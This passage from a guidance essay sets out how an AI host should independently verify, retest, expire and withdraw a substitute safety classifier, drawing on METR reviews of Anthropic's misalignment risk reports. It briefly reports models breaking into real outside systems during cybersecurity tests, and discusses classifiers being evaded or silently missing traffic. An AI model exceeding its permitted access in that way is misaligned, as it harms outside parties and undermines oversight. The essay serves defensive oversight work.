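The total-risk argument can justify running a weaker control but not calling it equivalent, because equivalence depends only on how the two controls compare. The argument is also less reliable when each company applies it alone. Ten hosts could each reason that attackers have nine other hosts to use, and all ten would then weaken their filters. A host that relies on this argument should therefore submit it to someone outside the company who can see what the other hosts are doing, such as the developer or a regulator.

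### Who should check the verdict

Payment security standards bar assessors from judging controls they helped design, and the host should follow the same rule. An independent checker also needs to see more than the company chooses to publish, as a recent review of Anthropic illustrates.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It split the case into eight claims. One was that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others were that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

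Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, checked this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

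Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have given the safeguards too much credit. The reasons also affect how long the verdict lasts. If a risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it may not stay low when the company trains a better model. A host's checker should therefore state separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the evidence supports it.

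METR has given other answers of this kind. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the February report, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In the terms used here, that verdict is "not shown". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

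Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto reduces the value of such a review, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked other reviews.

Access has since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have almost as much access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Gyges (2026) had objected to the plan a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that they would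 count as independent under the rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Wider access does not address the concern about revocation, but a host can partly address it by writing the checker's rights into its contract with the developer. The host would then break the contract if it dismissed the checker after a bad verdict.

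### What the checker has to see

At a minimum, the host should give the checker:

- the specification, including the entries marked "Unknown"
- the result for every attack, with the versions and thresholds of both controls
- every test that the host ran, including those that the substitute failed
- known incidents and misses, without redactions
- a list of every platform that carries traffic, with the number of conversations billed and the number checked on each
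- the means to run new attacks on the live system

The list of failed tests guards against a lucky pass, and the list of platforms guards against mistakes the company does not know it has made. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a mistake. The company had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. It then had to gather records to share with METR, and while doing so staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR therefore contributed to the discovery before it had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

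The checker should also be free to tell the public what is missing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but the table shows them how much of it they have to take on trust.

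Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will be able to tell. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that this has limits. For one of its investigations, METR published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. A host testing a biology filter has to withhold more, since publishing working attacks would help attackers. The host can still publish the number and kinds of attacks, the counts for each control, the intervals and the checker's name.

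### Triggers for a new test

Suppose the host buys the vendor's classifier after it passes. The verdict applies only to the tested version of each classifier, on one set of attacks and one group of customers. If any of these changes, the host needs to test again.

| Trigger | What to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The host upgrades the model | Both controls with the new model, and the new model with no filter | A more capable model can give an attacker more help in each answer that gets through |
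| Someone finds a new attack | Both controls on the attack and on variations of it | The old test could not include it, and it may defeat only the substitute |
| The host gains a new kind of customer, language or platform | False alarms, detection in that language or format, and coverage | Error rates depend on who is writing and how |
| The share of conversations flagged changes by more than 15% in a week | The software and its coverage, then the threshold | The classifier may have stopped running somewhere, or the traffic may have changed |
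| The vendor or the developer updates its classifier | Both classifiers, on the same new attacks | The old result compares versions that one of them no longer uses |

The 15% figure is based on the host's traffic. The vendor's classifier flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, or about 1,400 a week, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than 8%. If the classifier stopped running on a platform with a fifth of the traffic, flags would fall by about 20%, and the host would notice within a week.

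Flag rates are almost useless for detecting that attackers have found a way past the classifier. The host receives about two harmful conversations a day, so if the classifier began to miss all of them, daily flags would fall only from about 202 to 200. To detect this, the host has to keep sending attacks of its own. With 200 fresh attacks a month, a classifier that stops 94% should catch about 188. If its true rate fell to 85%, it would catch about 170, which is a clear warning. A fall to 92% would usually go unnoticed, so these monthly checks cannot replace the full test.

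Watching for a fall in the flag rate also won't reveal a platform that the classifier never covered. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed earlier that its classifiers were missing contractor traffic, and after disclosing the gap, it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A daily comparison of billed and checked conversations would expose such a gap at the host.

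### An expiry date

Triggers work only if someone notices them, so the verdict should also expire on a fixed date. The host then has to prove again that the verdict is right, instead of relying on it until somebody proves it wrong.

Six months is a reasonable limit for the vendor's classifier, because the AI Security Institute found a roughly 40-fold difference in break times between two models released six months apart. An accepted risk should expire sooner, perhaps after three months, because the host already knows that its protection is weaker. The PCI Security Standards Council also sets different intervals, requiring some organisations to confirm every three months that staff are following security procedures, review access rights every six months and review their technology every year.

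METR's experience also supports regular reassessment. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for judging misalignment risk than a single assessment when a model goes on sale. The same reasoning applies to a filter, because most of what can weaken it happens after launch.

### Withdrawing the verdict

A host that withdraws a verdict needs a fallback, such as blocking biology requests or switching to a weaker model. If the only alternative is to close the service, its managers will have a strong reason to doubt every warning. The host should therefore choose the fallback when it records the verdict, and practise turning it on.

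The Council's rules for some organisations whose security systems fail are a useful guide to the rest. These organisations must restore the protection, record when the failure started and ended, find its cause, deal with any security problems that arose during it, prevent a repeat and resume monitoring. For the host, dealing with those problems means searching stored conversations for attacks that got through. If it keeps conversations for 30 days and the failure lasted four months, it can search only the last of those months, and it should say so.

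The withdrawal should take effect from the day the protection failed, not the day somebody noticed. If the classifier stopped checking one platform on 1 February and the host found out on 20 April, customers on that platform did not have the promised protection for 78 days. The host should correct what it told those customers about that period. It should also tell the developer, because the developer's other hosts may have the same fault.
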